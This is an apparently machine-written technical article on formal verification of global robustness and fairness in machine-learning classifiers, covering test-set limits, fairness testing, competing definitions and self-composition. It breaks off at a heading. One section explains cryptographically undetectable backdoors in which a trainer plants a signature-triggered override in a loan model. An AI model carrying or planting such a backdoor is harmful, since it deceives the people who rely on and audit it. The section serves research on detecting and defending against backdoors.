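# Formal verification of global robustness and fairness in machine learning models

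## Why a test set cannot prove a property of all inputs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a specification on every input it can receive. It was first developed for hardware and conventional software, and researchers now also apply it to machine learning models, mainly neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Much of that work concerns robustness and fairness. A model is robust if small changes to an input do not change its decision. It is fair, in the sense used here, if features such as gender or ethnicity do not affect its decision. Either property is global if it holds for every input the model could receive, not only for the examples that have been collected.

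The models here are classifiers, functions that assign each input one of a finite number of classes. An input is a list of values, one for each feature, and the feature space is the set of all such lists. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, describe how a learning algorithm usually builds a classifier from a training set of examples labelled with their correct classes. Developers then measure its performance on a test set, a separate set of examples from the same source.

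Consider a small loan classifier that reads an applicant's monthly income (0 to 10,000 dollars), savings (0 to 100,000 dollars) and gender. It approves everyone who earns more than 4,000 dollars and rejects everyone who earns 4,000 or less and has savings of 20,000 or less. Among applicants with the same low income but larger savings, it approves the men and rejects the women. If one applicant in 5,000 has a low income and larger savings, a test set of 10,000 applicants contains two of them on average, and the probability that it contains none is about 14%. Even if some are included, an accuracy test would probably not reveal the bias, because it compares each decision with the recorded answer and does not rerun the classifier on the same applicant with the other gender.

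Testing every possible input is not feasible either. Income and savings are continuous, so the feature space is infinite. Even a finite feature space can be too large to test. Twenty features with ten possible values each give 10^20 inputs, which would take about three million years at a million inputs per second.

### Local robustness and the certified percentage

Most verification of neural networks concerns a narrower property. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, for a distance ε, if every input within that distance gets the same class as *x*. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, write it as

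∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The input *x* is fixed, and only *x*′ varies. A common distance measure is the largest change in any single feature, so the inputs near *x* form a small box around it. The property matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them.

Researchers usually report local robustness as the percentage of test inputs at which they can prove the property. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call this certified accuracy. Deciding exactly whether the property holds at even one input is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Many tools therefore compute approximate bounds on the network's output. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that the reported percentage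 is then a lower bound on the true one, because loose bounds leave some robust inputs uncertified. Verification tools are compared in a yearly contest. In 2025, eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Each certificate in such a percentage is a real proof, but the percentage is a sample statistic and is sometimes unstable. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their accuracy was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao tried to certify each network at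 100 test images, with a distance of 0.007. On average they certified 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation across networks of 28.9 points. They also split the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, but this link was weak for networks trained to recognise frost in pictures of Mars.

A certificate also covers very little of the feature space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, a box that extends 0.007 to either side of an image fills about one part in 10^1453 of the space of possible images. This figure overstates the practical gap, because most of the rest is noise that nobody would submit, but a gap remains. As Athavale and colleagues note, local robustness at one input gives no guarantee for any other. Local robustness also cannot be required at every input, because inputs right next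 to a boundary between two classes always violate it, so global definitions have to allow for those inputs.

### What a clean test run establishes

Testing supports a statistical statement about inputs nobody has tried. Let *p* be the unknown share of future inputs on which the model violates some property, and draw *n* inputs independently from the population the model will serve. The probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. If they all pass, one can reject with 95% confidence any value of *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The upper limit on *p* is therefore the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small *p*, the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

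Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting complication-free operations on more than 30 patients. The exact counts are close to the approximation. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 clean trials for a bound of one in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand.

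Ten thousand clean tests thus bound the failure rate at about 0.0003, so the model could still fail 300 times in every million decisions. Lowering the bound to one failure per million takes three million clean tests, and no number of tests lowers it to zero. With continuous features, even a failure rate of zero would not prove that the property holds for every input. If income varies continuously and the model fails only at an income of exactly 3,217.5 dollars, random sampling has probability zero of selecting that income.

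How strongly a test run with no failures counts as evidence depends on how common the failure would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for safety tests of language models by comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. A run of 520 trials with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same run is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% than at 0.1%, which is very weak evidence.

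All of this assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The assumption fails most obviously when someone chooses an input deliberately. A fraudster who finds one loan application that slips through can submit it repeatedly, even if such applications are one in ten million among honest customers. Developers can imitate the fraudster by running attack algorithms against their own model. However, these algorithms are heuristic searches, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that they can miss adversarial examples that exist. A network that withstands one attack may therefore fail against a stronger one.

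A low overall failure rate can also hide a high one in a small group. If a minority makes up 0.5% of applicants, a test set of 10,000 contains about 50 of its members. If all 50 pass, the bound on that group's failure rate is about 3/50, or 6%, which is two hundred times weaker than the bound for applicants as a whole. Calzavara and colleagues give this as a reason to verify fairness globally, since representative test data is hardest to collect for minorities, and fairness matters most for them.

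The population that a classifier is used on can also change. The loan classifier treats men and women differently when they have a low income and large savings, as many pensioners do. If the bank starts to advertise to retired people, the affected group might grow from one applicant in 5,000 to one in 50. The old test result would then no longer apply, even though the classifier had not changed. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, raise the same objection to guarantees that hold only with high probability over a given distribution.

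### Backdoors that queries cannot find

In the extreme case, the model's maker has hidden the violations. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company returns a model that scores well on the bank's held-out data, then charges customers a fee to learn how to alter the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

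Their construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can produce a code that matches a given message, and everybody else can check such codes but cannot forge them. The dishonest company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The altered model reads some low-order digits of the input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants; otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. Anyone who could find an input on which the two models disagree, merely by submitting inputs and reading the outputs, would have forged a signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can do that, so no feasible amount of testing will find a decision the company has altered.

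An inspector who can read the model's weights might notice a signature check. For certain simple models with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues gave other backdoors that stay hidden even from such an inspector. Backdoors this well hidden also limit verification. Suppose one training method always yields perfectly robust classifiers, and a backdoored version of it yields classifiers with an adversarial example near every input. If no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of classifier apart, then no efficient algorithm can reliably certify the robust ones, because sound certification would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. This argument does not apply to methods that are allowed exponential time.

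Later work has produced results that favour attackers and others that favour defenders. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a class of deep networks whose weights are all visible, using a different sort of backdoor, which makes distant inputs produce unusually similar outputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the true labels follow a sufficiently simple pattern. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only tamper with the labels of training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger condition.

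### Fairness testing as a search for violations

An ordinary test set seldom contains two people who differ only in gender, so it is poorly suited to finding discrimination. Fairness testing generates such pairs. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that looks for causal discrimination, which occurs when changing only the sensitive features changes the decision. Themis generates a random input, runs the software on it, and then runs the software again on copies in which only the sensitive features differ. It counts the input as discriminatory as soon as one copy gets a different decision. This does not require knowing the correct decision, because Themis only compares the outputs with each other. The causal discrimination score is the share of all possible inputs for which such a copy exists.

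Pairing inputs this way catches discrimination that group statistics miss. Galhotra and colleagues describe loan software that approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but the software applies different rules to each group. They applied Themis to 20 versions of eight decision systems, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Some of the techniques meant to remove discrimination failed, in the worst case discriminating against 98% of a part of the input domain.

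On the loan classifier above, Themis would do far better than the bank's test set. It draws inputs uniformly from the ranges of the features, not from the applicant population, and low incomes with large savings make up 32% of those ranges. A few random applicants would expose the problem. But if the classifier discriminated only when savings lay between 20,000 and 20,001 dollars, only four in a million inputs would be affected, and a sample of 10,000 random applicants would have about a 96% chance of including none of them.

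Themis stops sampling once its estimated margin of error is small enough. The margin is z·√(p(1 − p)/r), where *r* is the number of inputs so far, *p* is now the share of them that showed discrimination, and *z* depends on the confidence level. When Themis has found no discrimination, *p* and the margin are both zero for any *r*, so a score of zero looks exact when it is not. The rule of three gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, 3/r. The definitions also apply only to features with finitely many values, so a user must bin continuous ones, for example into ages below and above 40. Calzavara and colleagues object that such sampling can find examples of discrimination but cannot prove there are none.

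Later tools use better search strategies, but that objection still applies. According to *Fairway* (2020), *Aequitas* starts with random sampling, then perturbs each discriminatory input it has found to generate more nearby. This helps only if violations cluster and the random phase has already found one.

### Verifiers, counterexamples, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in a stated domain. If the property fails, the verifier should return a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the model. For the loan classifier, a counterexample is a man and a woman who each earn 3,500 dollars a month and have 25,000 dollars in savings, where the man gets the loan and the woman does not.

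This classifier is small enough to verify by hand. Its rules divide applicants into four groups: high earners, low earners with small savings, men with low incomes and large savings, and women with low incomes and large savings. The classifier can discriminate only if two applicants with identical income and savings fall into groups that get different decisions. Four pairs of groups get different decisions, but only the last two groups can have members who match on both features. If the bank corrects the classifier to approve those women as well, three pairs with different decisions remain, each of which includes the low earners with small savings. In none of these pairs can members of the two groups match on both income and savings. These three comparisons prove that the corrected classifier does not discriminate among infinitely many possible applicants, because they are based on its rules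 instead of its outputs.

A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property does hold. A test suite that reports "holds" after 10,000 clean runs is not sound, though any failure it finds is a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve but does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a real counterexample. A sound verifier can be incomplete. For example, a crude verifier might report "holds" only if none of the loan classifier's rules mentions gender. It would never certify an unfair classifier, but it couldn't reach a verdict on the corrected classifier if that still contained a rule that separates men from women and then approves both. If it reported a suspect pair of applicants anyway, the pair would be a spurious counterexample,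 because the model makes the same decision for both. Verifiers that approximate a neural network have the same problem in a less obvious form.

The condition "given enough time" matters because a complete method that runs out of time has proved nothing. Le and Cao allowed their verifier five minutes per image. Calzavara and colleagues call their fairness analysis complete in a different sense, meaning that the conditions it generates can eventually describe every input on which the classifier is fair.

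### Where testing does better

Testing only requires running the model, so the model's size hardly matters. Proof methods have to analyze the model's internals, and Gupta and colleagues report that they usually fail on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons. Their alternative is a monitor that checks a deployed model's decisions and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. They ran it on networks with more than 350 million parameters.

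Testing on realistic data also weights inputs by how often they occur. The original loan classifier discriminates on 32% of its input domain but affects one applicant in 5,000. Estimating how many customers the bank will wrong next year requires the second number, and a verifier that reports a counterexample provides neither. Galhotra and colleagues therefore let users of Themis measure discrimination on a chosen population as well as on all possible inputs.

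For common failures, a clean test can be better evidence than its critics suggest. Kaur calculates that, in deciding whether a failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure are stronger evidence for the lower rate than 520 trials with exactly one. The monitor of Gupta and colleagues checks only the inputs it receives, so neither a change in the population nor a strange input that nobody submits can invalidate its record. An alarm proves that the model violates the global property, but a long run without alarms does not establish whether the property holds.

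## How global robustness and fairness are defined for continuous features

The most direct way to make local robustness global is to let both inputs vary. On this definition, a classifier *f* is globally robust on an input domain *D*, for a distance ε, if

∀x, x′ ∈ D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Computer scientists call this a 2-safety property because a violation always consists of two runs of the model, neither of which is wrong on its own. When features are continuous, however, only classifiers that give every input the same class satisfy this naive definition. Researchers have proposed several repairs, but *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreement on which of the existing versions should define global robustness. The choice matters because the same network can satisfy one version and violate another.

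### Why only constant classifiers meet the naive definition

The loan classifier of the previous section rejects an applicant who earns 3,000 dollars a month and has 10,000 dollars in savings. If it were globally robust to a one-dollar change in income, raising the applicant's income by one dollar would leave the decision unchanged, and so would raising it by another dollar. After 2,000 such steps, the applicant would earn 5,000 dollars and still be rejected. But the classifier approves everyone who earns more than 4,000 dollars, so at least one step must change the decision, namely the step from 4,000 to 4,001 dollars.

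The general proof works the same way. If *D* is a box, the straight line between any two inputs *a* and *b* lies inside it. If we cut that line into pieces no longer than ε, the two ends of each piece have the same class, so *a* and *b* do too. Since *a* and *b* could be any inputs, the classifier is constant. A smaller ε requires more pieces, but the result is the same.

The result extends to any connected domain *D*. Consider the set of inputs in *D* reachable from *a* in steps of at most ε. Any input within ε of a reachable input is also reachable, so this set has no boundary inside *D*. Since *D* is connected and the set contains *a*, the set must be all of *D*.

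Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, consider other changes to images, such as brightening them or blackening a square of pixels. They state that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the naive definition for any non-trivial change. This is right for brightness. If one step can brighten every pixel by a quarter of its range, four steps turn any image white, so all images must share the white image's class. But the statement is too strong for a square in a fixed position, because a network that ignores the pixels in that square satisfies the definition and can still sort images by the remaining pixels. The naive definition forces a classifier to be constant only if the permitted changes, applied repeatedly, link every input to every other.

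*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) describes an exception that depends on ties. In its example, a function's two outputs are exactly equal on a strip of width 1, where either class counts as acceptable. Any two inputs with definite, different classes are therefore more than 1 apart, so the function is globally robust for ε = 1. Few trained networks would contain such a strip by accident, but several of the repairs below are designed to create one.

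### Fairness with and without a tolerance

Global fairness does not always run into this problem. Let *S* be the set of sensitive features, and let δ(x, S) contain every input that agrees with *x* on all other features. Calzavara and colleagues say that a classifier does not perform causal discrimination on *D* if

∀x ∈ D, ∀z ∈ δ(x, S): f(z) = f(x).

Changing only an applicant's gender leaves income and savings unchanged, and changing it again restores the original applicant. Applicants with different incomes are never linked, so the classifier can still decide by income. Any classifier that ignores the sensitive features satisfies the definition, but its decisions may still be unfair. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes this condition on a whole domain from its local version, which usually covers only regions around given individuals.

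A tolerance on the other features seems a natural addition. If a man who earns 3,000 dollars gets a loan, a woman who earns 3,001 should presumably get one too. Writing x_s for the sensitive features and x_n for the rest, Athavale and colleagues (2024) state the resulting definition as

∀x, x′: ‖x_n − x′_n‖ ≤ ε ∧ x_s ≠ x′_s → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

This brings the problem back. A man who earns 3,000 dollars must get the same decision as a woman who earns 3,001, because the definition covers people of different genders whose incomes differ by one dollar. She must in turn get the same decision as a man who earns 3,002. After 2,000 such comparisons, a man who earns 5,000 dollars must get the same decision as the first man. One more comparison, at equal income, extends this to a woman who earns 5,000. The same steps work for savings, so the classifier must be constant.

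*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses a more flexible definition in which each feature *i* has its own tolerance ε_i. Two individuals are similar if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature, and similar individuals must get the same decision. Any two values of a continuous feature can be connected by steps no larger than its tolerance, provided the tolerance is above zero, so the decision cannot depend on that feature. If all the features are continuous and have positive tolerances, the classifier must be constant. If only the sensitive features have positive tolerances, the classifier must ignore them but can use the others freely. For a continuous sensitive feature such as age, a tolerance of one year is therefore as strict as a tolerance of sixty.

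Categorical features behave differently from continuous ones because no small step leads from one category to the next. Khedr and Shoukry mention a version of the definition that requires two inputs to have equal categories and lets their numerical features differ by up to a fixed amount. A classifier that satisfies it can still output several classes, but only one for each combination of categories. Athavale and colleagues object that such a definition never allows a continuous feature to change the class, although most classifiers depend on continuous features doing so.

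When several sensitive features are listed, Athavale and colleagues' fairness condition compares two inputs only if they differ in all of those features. A classifier that approves only men of one ethnic group and women of another therefore passes when gender and ethnicity are both listed, because changing the two together never changes its decision, even though changing gender alone always does. Checking each sensitive feature separately, as they did in their experiments, avoids this problem. The definition of Calzavara and colleagues also avoids it, because δ(x, S) includes inputs that differ in only some of the sensitive features.

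### Similarity metrics and gradual decisions

An older definition of fairness escapes the constant by letting decisions change gradually. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a classifier *M* that gives each individual a probability for every possible outcome and then draws the outcome at random. They assume a similarity metric *d*, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how far apart two individuals are for the task at hand. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of individuals,

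D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where *D* measures the difference between two probability distributions. One choice for *D* is total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is simply the difference in approval probability. If one applicant has a 60% chance of a loan, another at distance 0.05 must have a chance between 55% and 65%. A walk in steps of 0.05 can then go from certain rejection to certain approval in 20 steps without violating the condition at any of them.

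Dwork and colleagues also offer a ratio-based measure, under which no outcome may be more than e^(d(x, y)) times as likely for one individual as for the other. In the same example, the second applicant's chance must be between about 58% and 62%.

The random draw is essential because if the bank instead approved everyone whose computed probability exceeded 50%, two almost identical applicants with probabilities of 49.9% and 50.1% would get opposite decisions. When a deterministic classifier gives two individuals different outcomes, the distance between those outcomes is always 1, so the condition allows different outcomes only for individuals whom the metric puts at maximum distance from each other.

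The function *d* must be symmetric, non-negative and zero between an individual and themselves, but it need not be a strict metric and can also be zero between two different people. Setting it to zero for people who differ only in gender gives them identical chances, which for a deterministic classifier means there is no causal discrimination.

Choosing the other distances is much harder. Dwork and colleagues call access to a justified metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also apply the condition to real individuals, a smaller set than all the inputs a model could receive. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by letting the difference in treatment exceed *d* by up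 to a small constant τ. It notes that sample-based methods cannot guarantee the condition for all pairs, for much the same reason that a test set cannot prove a global property.

### Bounding the change in output

A similar repair for robustness limits how much a numerical output can change. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust in its output ℓ if

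∀x, x′ ∈ D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε → |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)| ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single feature and *D* is a box. The output may drift by up to δ with every step, so distant inputs can have very different outputs. This suits controllers. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions.

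If the permitted change in output is proportional to the distance between inputs, the condition is |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖. When this bound holds for all pairs within ε, it also holds for distant pairs, because the straight line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε and the bounds for those steps added up. The value of ε therefore makes no difference, and the property is the same as having a Lipschitz constant of at most *L*, as *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* notes.

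Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that, for classifiers, a bound on how much the output changes does not show whether the class changes. A loan score that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 crosses a cutoff of 0.5, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.70 does not. However, if no output can change by more than δ, an input whose highest output leads the next by more than 2δ keeps its class.

### Abstaining near a boundary

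Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the classifier an extra class, written ⊥, which means that it declines to answer. Two answers count as compatible if they are equal or if at least one of them is ⊥. A classifier *F* is then globally robust if

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → F(x) and F(x′) are compatible.

The constant-classifier proof fails here because compatibility is not transitive: ⊥ is compatible with both "approve" and "reject", but they are not compatible with each other. A walk from one class to the other must land on ⊥ at least once, so a strip of abstentions at least ε wide must separate the classes.

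Leino and colleagues create this strip with Lipschitz constants. A network computes a raw score called a logit for each class, and the class with the highest logit wins. Let y_i be the logit of class *i*, let K_i be an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and let *j* be the winning class. The logit for abstaining is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε.

This is the highest value the strongest rival could reach, relative to the winner, if every logit changed as unfavourably as possible within distance ε. If the winner's logit, y_j, is still higher, no change within that distance can alter the class; otherwise, the network abstains.

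For example, suppose a network has one input *x* and two classes, A with logit *x* and B with logit 0, so it predicts A for positive inputs and B for negative ones. The logits' Lipschitz constants are 1 and 0. For a positive input, the abstaining logit is 0 + ε, so the network predicts A only if x > ε. For a negative input, it is x + ε, so the network predicts B only if x < −ε. Any input classified as A is therefore more than 2ε from any input classified as B, which is twice the separation the definition requires. To guarantee global robustness for ε, Leino and colleagues therefore compute the abstaining logit with ε/2.

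The guarantee holds by construction if the values K_i are true upper bounds. If they are too high, the network abstains more often than necessary but remains robust. Leino and colleagues include the abstain class during training so that the network abstains mostly on unrealistic inputs.

### A confidence threshold on one input or on both

Most existing networks have no abstain class, but their logits can serve a similar purpose. The softmax function converts logits z_1, …, z_n into probabilities, e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the highest of these is the network's confidence, conf(f(x)). Where two classes tie for first place, the confidence is at most 0.5. Athavale and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the robustness condition only where the confidence exceeds a threshold κ:

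∀x, x′ ∈ D: |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every i ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The model has to be confident only about *x*, so the property requires every confidently classified input to be locally robust. A fairness version replaces the condition on distance with a requirement that the two inputs differ in their sensitive features and that their other features differ by no more than each feature's tolerance.

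Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that this is often too strict and add the condition conf(f(x′)) > κ. Their two-sided property forbids only changes from one confident answer to another.

They show the difference with the two-class network above. Its confidence in class A is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which exceeds κ when x > ln(κ/(1 − κ)). For κ = 0.75, this threshold is ln 3, or about 1.10. By symmetry, the network is confident in class B when x is below −1.10.

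- The one-sided property compares a confident input with everything near it. The boundary is at 0, so an input just above 1.10 keeps its class as long as changes do not exceed 1.10. The property holds for ε up to about 1.10.
- The two-sided property compares only inputs from the two confident regions, which are 2.20 apart. It holds for ε up to about 2.20.

At ε = 1.5, the network therefore satisfies the two-sided property but not the one-sided one. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are a counterexample to the one-sided property because the network assigns 1.1 to A with 75% confidence and −0.4 to B with 60% confidence.

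On a box of continuous features, the one-sided property for ε implies the two-sided property for 2ε. If two confident inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both, so all three must have the same class. Leino and colleagues prove a lemma of the same form about locally robust points. The converse does not hold, because a network's confident regions can be far apart even when one of them lies right next to the boundary.

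The two-sided property is equivalent to the abstain definition if every answer with confidence of κ or less is replaced by ⊥. This suggests using it for systems that reject low-confidence answers. Athavale and colleagues describe an image that a network labels a dog with 95% confidence and, after a few pixels change, a cat with 60%. If the system rejects every answer below 80%, nobody acts on the wrong label, but if it acts on every answer, only the one-sided property rules this error out. The difference could matter more in a fairness check. Suppose a bank's network confidently approves a man and rejects an otherwise identical woman with 60% confidence. A two-sided fairness condition would ignore the pair. Even if the bank then sent her application to a human reviewer, she would face an extra review that he did not.

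The weaker property can be easier to prove. For a test network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9, the verifier proved the two-sided property in about 11 seconds but reached no verdict on the one-sided property within two hours.

Low thresholds bring back the original difficulty. In a network with two classes, every input except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5. At κ = 0.5, the one-sided robustness property is practically the same as the naive definition, and a proof would show that the network is constant on the box. Athavale and colleagues (2024) describe a search for the lowest threshold at which a network is robust or fair, starting at 0.5. For a two-class network with continuous features and positive tolerances, success at 0.5 would be a reason to check whether the network ever predicts more than one class.

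### The smallest margin that rules out a flip

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not fix a threshold in advance. They measure the network's confidence in a class *c* by its margin, the amount by which the logit of *c* exceeds the highest other logit:

C(x, c) = f_c(x) − max over i ≠ c of f_i(x).

The network is δ-globally robust for class *c* if no permitted change can alter the class of any input whose margin C(x, c) is at least δ. Fukuda and colleagues instead use δ to bound the change in output. The aim is to find the smallest such margin threshold, called the minimal globally robust bound. In the two-class example, the margin of class A is *x* itself, so the bound is ε for changes of up to ε.

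Like the 2024 confidence property, this condition is one-sided. With two classes, margin and confidence are interchangeable, because a margin *m* always gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With more classes, the confidence also depends on the lower-ranked logits, so in a five-class network a margin of 1.10 can give any confidence from 43% to almost 75%. A confidence above 75% implies a margin above 1.10, but the reverse is false.

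The definition also has a targeted version, for cases where some errors matter more than others. A developer might accept a network classifying a dog as a cat, but not as a truck. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen studied how blackening a small square near the centre of an image affects one network that classifies handwritten digits. This change could never make the network classify a five as a four if the original image's margin was above 2, but ruling out a zero required a margin above 13, a difference that a single bound for all target classes would hide.

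### Restricting the property to part of the domain

Another option is to keep a strict definition but apply it to a smaller region, which works well for causal discrimination. Calzavara and colleagues let the user choose a region, such as all customers with a salary above 4,000 dollars. The original loan classifier discriminates on its full domain but satisfies the definition in that region because it approves everyone there.

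The proof that the naive definition of global robustness forces a classifier to be constant also applies inside any connected region, so a region where the definition holds can contain only one class. To cover several classes, a verifier needs a separate region for each, with gaps wider than ε between regions of different classes. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports an attempt to find such regions for neural networks that classify anomalies from histograms. Each region's constraints had to hold for most of the known histograms of a class and provably guarantee that class. The search succeeded for some classes of one anomaly type, but found no suitable constraints for another class of that type or for any class of a second type.

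Definitions also differ in whether one or both inputs must lie in the region. Fukuda and colleagues, like Khedr and Shoukry, require both. Calzavara and colleagues require only the first, and compare it with every variant that has different sensitive features. If an auditor restricts a gender check to female applicants, their definition compares each woman with an otherwise identical man. If both inputs had to lie in the region, there would be no pairs to compare, and any classifier would pass.

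### Guarantees that cover no inputs

A property that applies to no inputs is vacuously true. Similarly, a network that always abstains trivially satisfies the definition of Leino and colleagues, and one that gives everybody the same probabilities trivially satisfies that of Dwork and colleagues. Confidence thresholds allow a less obvious shortcut, because anyone can lower a network's confidence without changing its decisions. Dividing all logits by the same number greater than 1 does this, since it keeps their order but moves the softmax probabilities closer together.

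The table shows the effect on the two-class network, with inputs from −5 to 5 and κ = 0.75. All four versions choose the same class for every input.

| Logits | Highest confidence | Share of inputs above κ | Largest ε, one-sided | Largest ε, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and 0 | 99.3% | 78% | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| x/2 and 0 | 92.4% | 56% | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| x/4 and 0 | 77.7% | 12% | 4.39 | 8.79 |
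| x/10 and 0 | 62.2% | 0% | any | any |

The last network would rank as the most robust by ε alone, although the proof covers none of its inputs. This manipulation does not affect the abstain rule of Leino and colleagues, because dividing the logits by ten also divides their Lipschitz constants by ten, so the network abstains on the same inputs. The minimal bound of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen shrinks with the logits, but they report it as a percentage of the largest margin the network can reach, so the scale cancels out.

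A correct bound can cover very little. In one of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's networks for handwritten digits, which has 2,077 neurons, the bound was 25% of the largest attainable margin for changes of up to 0.05 in every pixel, and 99% for shifting the image by one to three pixels in each direction. The most confidently classified images in the dataset reached only 42% on average, so the guarantee covers some realistic images for small pixel changes but probably none for shifts. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found the high bounds for such slight shifts counterintuitive.

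Athavale and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a guarantee could be vacuous, which would happen if no input reached the threshold. As a simple check, their tool runs the network on inputs from the middle of each region it analyses and looks for one above the threshold. It found such inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. For ACAS Xu, they proved robustness at several thresholds without showing that any input reaches them.

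Finding one input with confidence above κ shows that a guarantee is not empty, but the share of inputs above κ shows how much it covers. Random sampling can estimate this share well, over the input domain and among the people the model will serve. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues examined a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They found pairs that violated fairness by ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99 and proved that there were none at 0.999. The practical value of that proof depends on how many defendants the network classifies with more than 99.9% confidence.

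## Joining two copies of a network and solving exactly

Most neural network verifiers take a network, a box of inputs and a condition on the output, then search the box for an input that violates the condition. Global robustness and fairness concern pairs of inputs, so these verifiers cannot check them directly. The usual remedy is to join two copies of the network into a larger one that takes both inputs at once. Exact solvers can then prove or refute the property, but only for small networks.

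### From pairs of inputs to single inputs

In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a set of runs rather than on each run separately. "The output is never negative" is an ordinary property, because one run with a negative output refutes it. "Gender never affects the decision" is a hyperproperty, and it is also a 2-safety property because two runs are enough to refute it. The claim that a network's average confidence over all inputs is at least 80% is a hyperproperty but not a 2-safety property, because no pair of runs could refute it.

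Computer security has long used 2-safety properties. For example, a program keeps a password secret if any two runs that differ only in the password produce the same visible output. The absence of causal discrimination has the same form, with gender in place of the password. Security researchers check such properties by self-composition, running a program alongside a copy of itself with its own variables. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues applied this technique to confidence-based robustness and fairness. Their product network consists of two copies of the network f, with the same weights and no connections between them. It takes a pair (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)). A pair of inputs violates the original property exactly when the pair, treated as a single input to the product network, violates an ordinary property, so this step involves no approximation. According to Fukuda and colleagues,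 most verifiers for properties of several runs start from copies of this kind.

### The constraints for a small loan network

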